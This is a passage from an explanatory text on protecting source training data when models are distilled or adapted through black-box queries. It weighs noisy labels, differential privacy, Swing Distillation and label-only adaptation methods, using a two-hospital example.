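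The noise also makes the answers much less accurate. In a test with 500 photographs of house numbers and an ε of 1.5, the source model was right on 14.2% of the noisy images, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The user then averaged the noisy images in pairs, sent nearly 250,000 of the averages to the source and trained a student on the labels. The student was right on 45.7% of the original photographs. Averaging does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only images that already contain the noise. By the same reasoning, the guarantee for the user's images also covers the student, so B could publish the student.

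But this accuracy is still far too low for medical use. On pathology images, the researchers used an ε of 7 or 10, and e⁷ is about 1,100, so the formal protection is weak. Li, Mehta and Lie also say they don't aim to protect the provider's model beyond keeping it behind an interface, so Hospital A's patients would need a separate guarantee.

### Measures without a guarantee

Owners often use less demanding measures. Most of these reduce some kind of leakage, but none sets a limit on what a stronger attack could find. Returning only labels weakens most membership attacks on classifiers. Lowering the temperature makes a classifier's student reveal fewer members, removing duplicates reduces the extra exposure of repeated records, and plain distillation lowers the average membership risk.

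Other measures use noise without proving a limit on leakage. In *Swing Distillation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a student trained on a source model's answers learned to produce the names of email senders who appeared only in the source's data. To reduce this leakage, the researchers raised the temperature for tokens close to words such as "name" or "password", and added noise to the source's highest probabilities.

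One test of the method used a six-digit ID number planted in the source's training data. The million possible numbers were ranked by the probability each model gave them. On a news-summary task, the planted number ranked first in the source, about 113,000th in an ordinary student and about 688,000th in a student trained with the method, close to its rank of 732,000th in a student that never learned from the source. The method therefore removed most of the leakage that the test could detect. But it depends partly on a list of words that signal private information, and a stronger attack might still detect leakage. Even with the ordinary student, an attacker guessing in rank order would need about 113,000 tries to reach the planted number.

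### Black-box adaptation with a guarantee

Research on black-box domain adaptation tries to protect source data by limiting what the source shares. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Source-free Domain Adaptation via Two-stage Knowledge Distillation*, cite patient privacy as the reason to share only a model's outputs, and their method uses two rounds of distillation. In Tanwisuth, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *A Prototype-Oriented Clustering for Domain Shift with Source Privacy*, the source returns only hard labels. They describe the method as "fully preserving the privacy of the source data and model", but it adds no noise to the labels and offers no proof. The black-box methods that Liang and colleagues review in their 2024 paper differ mainly in how they improve on the source's answers, and none seems to have a formal guarantee for the source's records.

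Some adaptation methods do have such a guarantee, but it protects the user's data, not the source's. *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* (Bassily, Mohri and Suresh, 2022) and *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees* (Bassily, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) present methods of this kind, and both assume that the source's data is public. In the hospital example, these methods would protect B's patients but not A's.

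A could protect its patients without a new adaptation method by answering B's queries with a noisy vote. B could then run an existing method that needs only labels, and the privacy guarantee would still hold because of post-processing. But these methods usually query the source on every image. With the noise in the PATE example and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the general formula gives an ε of about 670 for labelling the 55,000 photographs in VisDA. Agreement among A's models would lower that figure, but models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, such as scans from another hospital's machine. B could instead ask for only a few hundred labels and learn the rest from the structure of its own scans, as PATE's student does.

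Alternatively, A could train its classifier with differential privacy and answer every query without further privacy loss. The classifier would be less accurate on A's own scans, and probably worse still on B's. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the lost accuracy B's adaptation could recover.
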